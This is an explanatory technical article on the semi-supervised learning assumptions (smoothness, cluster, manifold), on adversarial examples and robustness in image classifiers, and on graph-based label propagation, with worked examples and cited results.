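# The cluster and manifold assumptions in semi-supervised learning, and whether they explain robustness to small input perturbations

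## What are semi-supervised learning and robustness to small perturbations?

Semi-supervised learning is machine learning that trains a classifier on both labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct classes, and unlabelled examples, which are inputs alone. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A trained classifier is robust to small perturbations if its answer stays correct when someone alters the input slightly. Research on semi-supervised learning grew out of a shortage of labels, and most current research on robustness grew out of the discovery of a weakness in image recognition in 2013. Both subjects share the idea that inputs close to each other usually belong to the same class.

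### Learning from unlabelled data

Supervised learning uses only labelled examples, which are slow to produce because a person has to look at each one. Unlabelled examples are often much easier to get. A program can collect a million web pages overnight, but sorting them by topic takes people months. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) describes the standard setting, in which the algorithm receives some points with labels and some without. The goal, as in supervised learning, is to predict the label of a given input.

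The input distribution, p(x), describes how often different inputs occur. The label rule, p(y|x), gives the probability of each label y given the input x. A classifier needs p(y|x), but unlabelled examples are samples from p(x) alone, so they can help only if p(x) carries information about p(y|x).

Suppose the input is the length of a fish and the label is its species. If lengths cluster around 10 cm and 30 cm, with almost nothing in between, and each cluster is one species, then the lengths of a few thousand unlabelled fish show where the gap is. One labelled fish from each cluster is then enough to identify the species on each side. But if lengths are spread evenly from 5 to 40 cm and the species changes at 17 cm, even a million unlabelled lengths would not reveal that boundary. If the two clusters are instead young and old fish, with both species in each, a learner that puts its boundary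 in the gap will be wrong. Chapelle and colleagues warn that unlabelled data can lower accuracy by misguiding the inference in this way. The smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions are different ways of stating the link between p(x) and p(y|x) that semi-supervised learning relies on.

Transductive methods predict labels only for the unlabelled points they were given, while inductive methods produce a function that assigns a class to any point in the input space. Vladimir Vapnik, who pioneered transduction in the 1970s, argued against solving a harder problem as a step towards an easier one, so a user who needs a hundred labels should not first learn a rule for every possible input. Chapelle and colleagues knew of no experiments showing that this directness helps by itself. They saw ample evidence that, where transductive methods did better, the gain came from using the unlabelled data.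 The distinction matters for robustness because a slightly altered image is a new point, and a purely transductive method cannot label it until someone extends the method or runs it again with that point included.

The oldest method of this kind is self-training, which Scudder (1965), Fralick (1967) and Agrawala (1970) proposed. It trains a classifier on the labelled points, uses that classifier to label some of the unlabelled ones, retrains on the enlarged set, and repeats. In the 1970s statisticians fitted bell-shaped distributions to labelled and unlabelled points together, and in the 1990s text classification revived interest in the field. Graph methods, which link similar points and make predictions from the links, appeared in the early 2000s and were the field's most active area by 2006.

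### Images as points in space

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much of the research on robustness, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Researchers usually scale each value to lie between 0 and 1. Image files commonly store 256 levels per value, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255.

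A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each coordinate, and a norm measures its size. Two norms are standard:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet.

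These budgets permit quite different changes, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the norm and ε. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity budget but moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows one colour value to move by half its full range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

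Three collections of images recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck; Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet holds much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes in its usual version.

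### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within the budget, to make the classifier err without changing the input's true class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named such examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which studied image networks. They searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled every picture in an assorted set "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see.

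Random noise does far less damage than perturbations designed to cause errors. On MNIST, designed perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations built against one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, built perturbations against the first, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel, and fed the images to the second, which misclassified 43% of them. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

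A linear classifier shows how a change too small to notice can do this. Suppose the classifier computes a score by multiplying each of the 3,072 values of an image by a weight and adding up the results, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let some cat picture score +0.5. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. (Ignore values already at the end of their range.) Each change moves the score down by only 0.01 × 0.031, or 0.00031. But there are 3,072 of them, and they all push the same way:

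3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from +0.5 to about −0.46, and the answer becomes "dog". If the attacker picked the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.017. With ten input values instead of 3,072, even the best attack would move the score by only 0.003.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score can shift by ε × m × n, so for a fixed ε, the possible shift grows with the number of inputs. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.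 Trained neural networks are not linear, so this result does not establish how far the same arithmetic explains their failures.

### Measuring robustness and training for it

Ordinary accuracy, which the literature calls clean accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. In symbols, for a classifier f and n test examples,

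robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because its definition covers all allowed perturbations. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since an attack may miss an adversarial example. The usual test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model classified correctly under the earlier ones. It can still overestimate robust accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard, one CIFAR-10 entry has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack.

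A network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, can be used to guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. If the constant is L, then moving the input a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses networks whose constant is at most 1 and which give each class a score. An L2 perturbation of size ε can then change the gap between two scores by at most √2 × ε, so if the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no perturbation of size ε or smaller can change the prediction. The share of inputs with such a lead is the guaranteed minimum. Ordinary networks lack a useful guarantee of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the constant of AlexNet layer by layer, and their eight bounds multiply to roughly 790,000. A bound that large rules out almost no adversarial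 examples, though it does not prove that any exist.

The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, that is, training on inputs that have first undergone a damaging change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

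θ is the network's parameters, and the loss measures how wrong its output is. For each training image, the algorithm takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. It then adjusts the network using the altered image and its original label. Using seven steps per image, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under their strongest direct attack at 8/255. The same network design reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

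Accuracy has since improved slowly. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with the same L-infinity budget and found lower averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

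A perfect score is probably the wrong target. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who built that top model, showed people the attacked images that fooled it (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images is about 90%, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. The benchmark counts those images as failures, although they are not strictly adversarial examples because their true class has changed. Still, the gap between the model's 74% and 90% is large for a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes.

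### Where the two subjects meet

Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 discovery already involved the assumptions behind semi-supervised learning. They observed that tiny changes to an image do not normally change what it shows, so a classifier that generalises well should give the right answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each training image. They concluded that this smoothness assumption "does not hold" for deep networks. They thus made two separate claims, that the true labels of images are smooth at small distances and that the labels networks predict are not.

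If the true labels are smooth, and if images of each class gather in clusters or along surfaces separated by sparse regions, then a slightly altered image should still have neighbours of its own class, and a classifier that relies on those neighbours should be robust. This argument can fail in several ways. The gap between classes may be smaller than the largest allowed perturbation. A robust classifier may exist but need more examples than anyone could collect. Or training may produce networks that don't use this structure even where it exists. These possibilities leave open how much of robustness the cluster and manifold assumptions explain.

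## What do the smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions say, and how do they differ?

Whether the structure of the data can make a classifier robust depends on which assumption about that structure one starts from. Chapelle and colleagues list five:

- Supervised smoothness: if two inputs are close, their labels should be close.
- Semi-supervised smoothness: if two inputs in a high-density region are close, their labels should be close.
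- Cluster assumption: if two inputs are in the same cluster, they are likely to belong to the same class.
- Low-density separation: the decision boundary should lie in a low-density region.
- Manifold assumption: high-dimensional data lie roughly on a low-dimensional manifold.

The density of a region is the share of inputs that fall in it, relative to its size. A decision boundary is the set of points where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and it may bend through the space around it.

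### From smoothness to clusters

Every method that learns from examples needs some form of supervised smoothness, since otherwise a finite training set would give no information about new inputs. The semi-supervised version is weaker because it requires the labels of close neighbours to agree only in dense regions, so labels may change freely where inputs are rare. Unlabelled examples help because they show which regions are dense.

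Semi-supervised smoothness also applies along chains of neighbouring points. A labelled point's close neighbour should share its label, and so should the neighbour's neighbour, and so on, as long as the path stays in a dense region. A common definition of a cluster is a set of points that short curves can connect without leaving dense regions. Under that definition, the cluster assumption follows from semi-supervised smoothness, and Chapelle and colleagues call it a special case.

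They also argue that the cluster assumption and low-density separation are equivalent. A decision boundary that runs through a dense region cuts the cluster containing that region into two classes, which violates the cluster assumption. Conversely, if many objects of two classes share a cluster, the boundary between them has to pass through a dense region, which violates low-density separation. They give the example of handwritten 0s and 1s. A digit exactly on the boundary would look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

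Under the cluster assumption, each cluster should contain only one class, but a class may span several clusters. For example, fire engines and pickups might form separate clusters within the class "truck". Points on opposite sides of a sparse region may therefore have the same label or different ones. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) makes the stronger claim that the outputs for such points must differ, which would put fire engines and pickups in different classes.

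"Decision boundary" has two meanings here, and robustness involves both. The first is the boundary of the best possible classifier, which is determined by the data distribution. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) places it where p(y|x) crosses 0.5. The second is the boundary of a trained classifier. Many semi-supervised algorithms push this second boundary into sparse regions, in the hope that the first boundary is there too.

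### Two manifold assumptions with one name

The manifold assumption in the list above is purely geometric. It is appealing because it avoids a problem with high-dimensional space, where points have few close neighbours. If data are spread evenly through a cube, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them needs sides 10% as long as the full cube's in two dimensions, 63% as long in ten, and 99.85% as long in 3,072, where "nearby" points are therefore spread over almost the whole range. If the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the difficulty depends only on the manifold's own dimension. In *Semi-Supervised Learning on Riemannian Manifolds*, Belkin and Niyogi (2004) use the example of a handwritten 0. Five numbers describe an ellipse, and they guess that a real handwritten 0 needs no more than 15 or 20, far fewer than the number of pixels in its image.

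None of this concerns labels. Someone could relabel every image by tossing a coin, and the geometric form would remain as true as before.

Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, assume something else. If two points are close along the manifold, then p(y|x) should be similar at both. Distance along the manifold, or geodesic distance, can be much longer than the straight line, just as a walk round a lake is longer than a swim across it. In symbols, this label form requires that

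∫ ‖∇ₘ p(y|x)‖² dP(x)

be small, where the integral runs over the manifold. The gradient ∇ₘ measures how steeply the label probability changes along the manifold, and P weights each place by how often inputs occur there. A steep change matters little where inputs are rare.

Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, note that the shared name has caused confusion. The book by Chapelle and colleagues contains both versions, the geometric form in its introduction and the label form in a chapter by Sindhwani, Belkin and Niyogi. Surveys also use the name inconsistently. Ouali and colleagues give the geometric form, while *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) gives the label form.

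Only the label form fits the claim that the manifold assumption is a case of semi-supervised smoothness. If the manifold stands in for the dense regions, semi-supervised smoothness becomes ordinary smoothness with distances measured along the manifold, which is the label form. Mey and Loog go further and call it essentially the cluster assumption, with a cluster redefined as a set of points close to one another on the manifold. That goes a little too far, because points linked by a chain of close neighbours need not be close to each other. Neighbouring points along a dense path might have label probabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. Each step is small, as the label form requires, but the two ends of the path belong to different classes.

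### Four test cases

Simple cases show how far the assumptions come apart.

| Case | One class per cluster | Low-dimensional manifold | Labels change slowly along it | Gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking moons | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digit turned from 6 to 9 | no | yes | yes, if the label changes gradually | no |
| Distant clusters that fill every dimension | yes | no | does not apply | yes, for nearly all points |
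| Checkerboard over uniform data | no | no | does not apply | no |

The two-moons dataset is the field's favourite example, and it satisfies all three assumptions. Suppose each class is a half circle of radius 1 in the plane, and the two interlock with a narrowest gap of 0.5. The tip of one moon is then 0.5 from the other class but 2 from its own far end, or about 3.14 along the curve, so a learner with few labels and only straight-line distance is easily misled. Belkin and colleagues tested three methods on two moons with 200 points, of which one per class was labelled. A standard support vector machine, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the labelled points, made no use of the other 198. Their own method added a penalty for change along the manifold, and its boundary followed the moons. A transductive support vector machine is designed around low-density separation, so it also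 looks for a boundary far from the unlabelled points. These data have such a boundary, but the method failed to find it, probably because its search got stuck in a local optimum.

In the second case, someone rotates a handwritten 6 through 180 degrees until it becomes a 9. The images trace a curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold in 784-dimensional pixel space. If every angle is equally common, no part of the curve has low density. Both classes then belong to one cluster, and the cluster assumption fails because the true boundary crosses that cluster where the density is as high as anywhere else on the curve. The label form holds if people's readings shift gradually from "6" to "9", but fails at one point if they switch abruptly.

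Chapelle and colleagues built a benchmark much like this, called Digit1, from artificial images of a 1 with five degrees of freedom. The class depends on whether the digit leans left or right. With ten labels, a standard support vector machine misclassified 30.6% of the images, while a method that penalises changes in its predictions along the manifold misclassified 5.4%. So unlabelled data can help a lot even when there is no gap between the classes.

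A strict gap between classes is sufficient for robustness, but high robust accuracy needs only that few inputs lie near the true boundary. In the digit example, which has no gap, suppose an attacker can change an image just enough to turn the digit by one degree. The attacker can then move images within one degree of the boundary across it. Those images span 2 degrees out of 180, so the best classifier loses only about 1% of its robust accuracy.

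The third case has clusters but no manifold. Chapelle and colleagues' version, g241c, draws each class from a bell-shaped distribution in 241 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 2.5 apart. The clusters overlap enough that even the best boundary, halfway between the centres, misclassifies about 10.6% of points. Along the line between the centres, the density at this boundary is still nearly 90% of its peak. Distances between points are almost useless for telling the classes apart, since two points of the same class are typically 21.95 apart and two points of different classes 22.10. With 100 labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest labelled point, had an error rate of 43.9%. A method that first clustered all the points had an error rate of 13.5%, not far from the best possible.

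In the same example, a typical point is only 1.25 from the boundary but 22 from other points in its class, so an attacker who knows the right direction can move it across the boundary with a relatively small change. A random change of the same length moves the point only about 0.08 in that direction. If the centres are instead 20 apart, nearly every point is at least 6 from the boundary. The classes are then robustly separable even though the data fill all 241 dimensions, so robustness does not require a low-dimensional manifold.

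On the checkerboard, inputs are spread evenly and the class alternates from square to square. Supervised smoothness holds inside each square, but there are no clusters or sparse regions, so unlabelled points don't help, just as they didn't with the evenly spread fish lengths. The number of squares also grows exponentially with dimension, as Chapelle and colleagues point out for regularly alternating labels. With eight squares per side, there are 64 in two dimensions and about a billion in ten.

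Robustness also disappears as the number of dimensions grows. If the squares have sides of length 1 and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.05, a classifier that labels the whole board correctly is robust only at points more than 0.05 from every edge. That is 81% of the points in two dimensions, 35% in ten and 0.003% in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere would do better, because it is right half the time and no attack can change its answer.

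### The argument for robustness in four steps

Ouali and colleagues infer from the cluster assumption that a small perturbation is unlikely to change an example's class. That is a claim about true classes, and getting from there to a robust trained classifier takes four steps:

1. Gaps wider than twice the perturbation budget separate the classes.
2. So a classifier exists that is correct at every data point and gives the same answer everywhere within the budget around it.
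3. A training set of realistic size contains enough information to find such a classifier.
4. The learner in use does find one.

Step 1 adds a minimum gap between classes to the assumptions. Low-density separation requires few inputs near the boundary, but it does not specify how wide the sparse region must be. The gap has to be twice the attacker's budget, ε, because an attacker can move points of both classes. If a cat picture and a dog picture are 2ε apart, a change of size ε can move either one to the midpoint, where a classifier can give only one answer. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For the moons, r is 0.25. The value of r depends on the norm and the space in which distance is measured. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by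 Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) imposes the cluster assumption on a network's intermediate features, where distances differ from those between pixels.

Yang and colleagues prove step 2 for r-separated classes. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class, so using it requires knowing where every class lies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves a partial converse. If a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a tiny part of the input space. Concentration in this sense does not require a low-dimensional manifold, as the bell-shaped clusters show.

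A robust classifier might exist as a mathematical function but be too large to build. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) notes that if separation is the only assumption, the model size needed in the worst case suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

Step 3 is about data. A classifier that predicts from neighbours needs training points close to wherever a new input may fall. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports proofs that such classifiers are robust on well-separated classes if the training set is large. Simpler classifiers can also have difficulty. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers two classes that a straight line can separate with exactly the required gap. Many lines classify these data correctly, but only one is robust, and a learner must see examples from the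 very edges of both classes to find it. A wider gap makes this much easier. Prach and Lampert also place the practical difficulty in step 3, in learning robust classifiers that generalise beyond their training data.

Step 4 is about the learner. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, divide the possible causes of fragility in nearly the same way: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They doubt the first because people seem to be robust classifiers of images. They argue against the second by proving that, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one for a broad set of tasks, although their method may need an impractical amount of computing time.

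Their main result supports the third. They construct a task that a standard linear classifier learns easily, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. Yet any algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data, as most common ones do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension to find a robust classifier. The proof shows that steps 1 to 3 can hold while step 4 fails. It does not show that photographs are like the constructed task. The transductive support vector machine's failure on the moons had a more ordinary cause.

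### Away from the data

All five assumptions concern places where data occur. They leave a classifier free to do anything elsewhere, and a perturbed input is usually elsewhere.

For example, suppose the moons have a third coordinate that is zero for every data point. One classifier scores each point by half the difference between its distance to the lower moon and its distance to the upper one, both measured in the plane. Points on the upper moon score between 0.25 and 0.6, and points on the lower moon between −0.6 and −0.25, so the sign of the score classifies them all correctly. A second classifier adds 100 times the third coordinate to this score. It gives the same answers on all the data, and its answer never changes along either moon. But moving any point by 0.01 in the third direction can shift its score by 1, which is enough to flip the answer. The gap between the moons would allow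 a classifier to withstand perturbations of almost 0.25, about 25 times as large.

This second classifier even satisfies low-density separation, because its boundary runs through space that contains no data. Yet the boundary passes within 0.01 of every data point. Robustness requires a boundary far from the data, and a boundary in an empty region can still be close to it.

An off-manifold perturbation moves an input away from the manifold, and an on-manifold perturbation moves it along the manifold. Belkin and Niyogi define their classifiers only on the manifold, so the classifiers are undefined for points off it. Belkin and colleagues call smoothness perpendicular to the manifold irrelevant to classification, which is correct as long as every input lies on the manifold, but an attacker has no reason to keep inputs there. The manifold's codimension is the number of independent directions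 that lead off it. If CIFAR-10 images occupied a 30-dimensional manifold, 3,042 of the 3,072 independent directions would lead off it.

The method of Belkin and colleagues does control the function off the manifold, using a second penalty on functions that vary sharply anywhere in the input space. They include it because a finite sample does not determine a function and because the manifold assumption may fail. On the flat moons, this penalty would favour the classifier that ignores the third coordinate over the one that multiplies it by 100. The protection comes from the penalty rather than the assumptions, since both classifiers fit the assumptions equally well.

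## How does label propagation turn the assumptions into predictions?

The smoothness, cluster and manifold assumptions describe data, but a learner still needs a procedure that uses them to predict labels. Label propagation, one of the simplest, links similar points in a graph and spreads the few known labels along the links until every point has a value. Unlabelled points help because they supply most of the links.

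### Building the graph

Every data point, labelled or unlabelled, becomes a node of the graph. A common rule joins two points with an edge if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, and k = 10 is a typical choice. Each edge has a weight that measures how similar its two ends are, usually the Gaussian weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ sets the distance over which points count as similar. With σ = 0.5, the weight is 0.61 for points 0.5 apart, 0.14 for points 1 apart and 0.0003 for points 2 apart.

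On the two moons, this graph separates the classes without using any labels. With 100 evenly spaced points on each moon, neighbouring points are about 0.03 apart, and even at the tip of a moon, the ten nearest neighbours all lie within 0.32 along the curve. The gap between the moons is 0.5, so no edge crosses it, and the graph splits into two disconnected pieces. One label in each piece is then enough to classify every point. In real data, some edges usually connect points from different classes. If the cluster assumption holds, there are few such edges, because sparse regions contain few points, and they have low weights, because they are long.

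Label propagation gives each node i a number f(i), and a penalty measures how unevenly these numbers are spread over the graph:

E(f) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (f(i) − f(j))²

The double sum counts each edge twice and the ½ corrects for that, so E is the weighted sum of squared differences across edges. A large difference adds a lot to E if the edge is heavy but little if it is light. In matrix form, E(f) = fᵀLf, where L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. W holds the edge weights, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries dᵢ are the row sums of W.

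This penalty is close to the label form of the manifold assumption. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, consider what happens as the number of points grows and σ shrinks slowly enough. After rescaling, the penalty approaches

J(f) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² p(x)² dx

The label form weights the squared gradient by the density p, and the graph penalty weights it by p². Where the data are half as dense, the same slope adds only a quarter as much to the graph penalty, so minimizing the penalty strongly favors functions that change in sparse regions.

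### The harmonic solution

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, fixed the labelled points at 0 or 1 and chose the other values to minimise E. At the minimum, the derivative of E with respect to each unlabelled value f(j) is zero, so

Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (f(j) − f(i)) = 0, and therefore f(j) = (1/dⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f(i)

Each unlabelled point's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values, which makes the function harmonic. A connected graph has exactly one harmonic solution, and its values stay between 0 and 1 because an average lies between the smallest and largest values averaged. The simplest decision rule assigns class 1 to every point with a value above 0.5. With more than two classes, the method computes one set of values per class and assigns each point to the class with the highest value.

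There are two ways to compute the solution. One is to start with arbitrary values at the unlabelled points and keep replacing each by the average of its neighbours, while holding the labelled points fixed. This is where the name "label propagation" comes from. The other is to solve a linear system directly. If u marks the unlabelled points and l the labelled ones, then

f_u = (D_uu − W_uu)⁻¹ W_ul f_l

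The value f(j) is also the probability that a random walk from the unlabelled point j reaches a point labelled 1 before one labelled 0. At each step, the walk moves to a neighbour with probability proportional to the weight of the connecting edge. The values are also the voltages in an electrical circuit where each edge is a resistor with conductance wᵢⱼ, the points labelled 1 are held at one volt, and the points labelled 0 are grounded.

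In a chain of five points, edges join each point to the next, and the first point has label 0 and the last has label 1. If all four edges have weight 1, label propagation gives the three points in between the values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The values rise evenly along the chain, so the middle point is tied between the two labels.

Now cut the weight of the third edge, between the third and fourth points, to 0.1. The values become 1/13, 2/13 and 12/13. The averaging rule confirms the third point's value:

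(1 × 1/13 + 0.1 × 12/13) / 1.1 = 2/13

In a chain, the weight of an edge times the difference between the values at its ends is the same for every edge, just as the same current flows through every resistor in a row. The edge with a tenth of the weight therefore has ten times the difference, and 10/13 of the total change occurs across the gap. The middle point is no longer tied. A random walker who starts there steps back with probability 10/11 and crosses the gap with probability 1/11, and reaches the point labeled 1 before the point labeled 0 only 15% of the time.

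The gap needn't be wide for this to happen. If neighbouring points are normally 1 apart and σ = 0.5, a gap of 1.47 reduces the weight to a tenth of its usual value. But the effect depends heavily on σ. With σ = 2, the same gap would reduce the weight by only about 13% and have little effect on the method.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on text and on handwritten digits. They linked each online newsgroup message to its ten nearest neighbours by word content. The harmonic solution did much better on these messages than a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear-type classifier trained on the labels alone. They suggest this is because one message quotes part of another, a third quotes the second, and so on, so a chain of similar messages can connect messages that share few words. The same chaining leads from semi-supervised smoothness to the cluster assumption.

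The 0.5 threshold worked poorly for telling the digits 1 and 2 apart, because most values came out close to 1 and so most images were put in the class "1". The ranking of the images was still useful, so Zhu and colleagues rescaled the values to make the total for each class match its expected share of the data, a step they named class mass normalisation. With 92 labelled and 2,108 unlabelled digits, accuracy was 94.7% with the plain threshold and 97.3% after rescaling. Fitting a separate σ to each pixel raised these figures to 98.0% and 98.6%.

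### Letting the labels give way

The harmonic solution never revises a label it was given, so a mislabelled point keeps its wrong label and spreads it to its neighbours. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, relaxed this. Their table F has a row for each point and a column for each class. A second table, Y, holds the starting labels, with a 1 in the correct column for each labelled point and zeros everywhere else. They first normalise the weights, S = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and then repeat

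F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y

At each step, a point takes a share α of its new scores from its neighbours and 1 − α from its starting label. The scores converge to

F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

and each point gets the class with the highest score in its row. The inverse is the sum I + αS + α²S² + …, so every route from a labelled point contributes, and a route of t steps is discounted by αᵗ. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.99, at which a route of 100 steps still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value. The same F* minimises a sum of two terms: a smoothness penalty like E, computed on normalised scores, and μ times the squared distance between F and Y, where α = 1/(1 + μ).

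On the two-moons data, with one labelled point per class, the labels had spread along both moons after 400 steps. On 3,874 scanned digits from 1 to 4, the method had lower error rates than a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and the harmonic solution with class mass normalisation. Zhou and colleagues gave the competing methods their best parameter settings because they knew of no reliable way to choose settings with so few labels. A user without the test labels would probably do worse with any of these methods.

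They also changed the similarity measure to allow for one-pixel shifts, which reduced the error rate to about 1% with 30 labels. They built this tolerance into the graph by deciding that a shifted digit was the same digit; it did not come from the unlabelled data alone.

### From a graph to a function

All of these methods are transductive, so they assign values only to the nodes of the graph. There are two standard ways to get a prediction for a new input.

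The first is to learn a function on the whole input space from the start. This is the manifold regularisation of Belkin and colleagues, which did well on the two moons. With l labelled and u unlabelled points, it chooses f to minimise

(1/l) Σᵢ V(xᵢ, yᵢ, f) + γ_A ‖f‖²_K + (γ_I / (l + u)²) fᵀLf

The loss V measures the error on each labelled point, and the last term is the graph penalty. The middle term is the penalty that also restrains f off the manifold, computed with a kernel K, a similarity function defined for any two inputs, such as a Gaussian. The constants γ_A and γ_I weight the two penalties. With γ_I = 0, the unlabelled points have no effect and the objective becomes that of an ordinary support vector machine or least-squares classifier, depending on V.

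Belkin and colleagues proved that the best f always has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where the sum runs over all l + u points and the coefficients aᵢ come out of the minimisation. The search over functions thus reduces to a search over l + u numbers, and the formula gives a value for any x. In the purely supervised version, the sum runs over the labelled points only, so here the unlabelled points add both a constraint on f and extra terms to build it from. The graph penalty doesn't depend on kernels and can just as well be added to the loss of a neural network.

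The second way keeps the propagated values and extends them. Delalleau, Bengio and Le Roux (2005), in *Efficient Non-Parametric Function Induction in Semi-Supervised Learning*, add the new point x to the graph, hold all the existing values fixed, and minimise the penalty over the new value alone. The result is

f(x) = Σⱼ w(x, xⱼ) f(xⱼ) / (Σⱼ w(x, xⱼ) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Apart from ε, the formula is the same averaging rule applied to one more point. If w is 1 for the k nearest neighbours and 0 for all others, the formula is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Unlike an ordinary one, it also uses unlabelled points as neighbours, with the values that propagation gave them.

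For example, if the five points of the chain are at 0, 1, 2, 3.47 and 4.47, with values 0, 1/13, 2/13, 12/13 and 1, and σ = 0.5, then a new point at 2.5 is in the gap but closer to the left side. The formula gives it 0.31, so it joins class 0.

The formula is a shortcut. Adding the new point to the graph and solving the whole system again would also change the old points' values, but when the graph already has thousands of points, one more usually makes little difference. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux note in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (2006) that the shortcut takes time proportional to n, the number of points, whereas solving the system again takes time proportional to kn².

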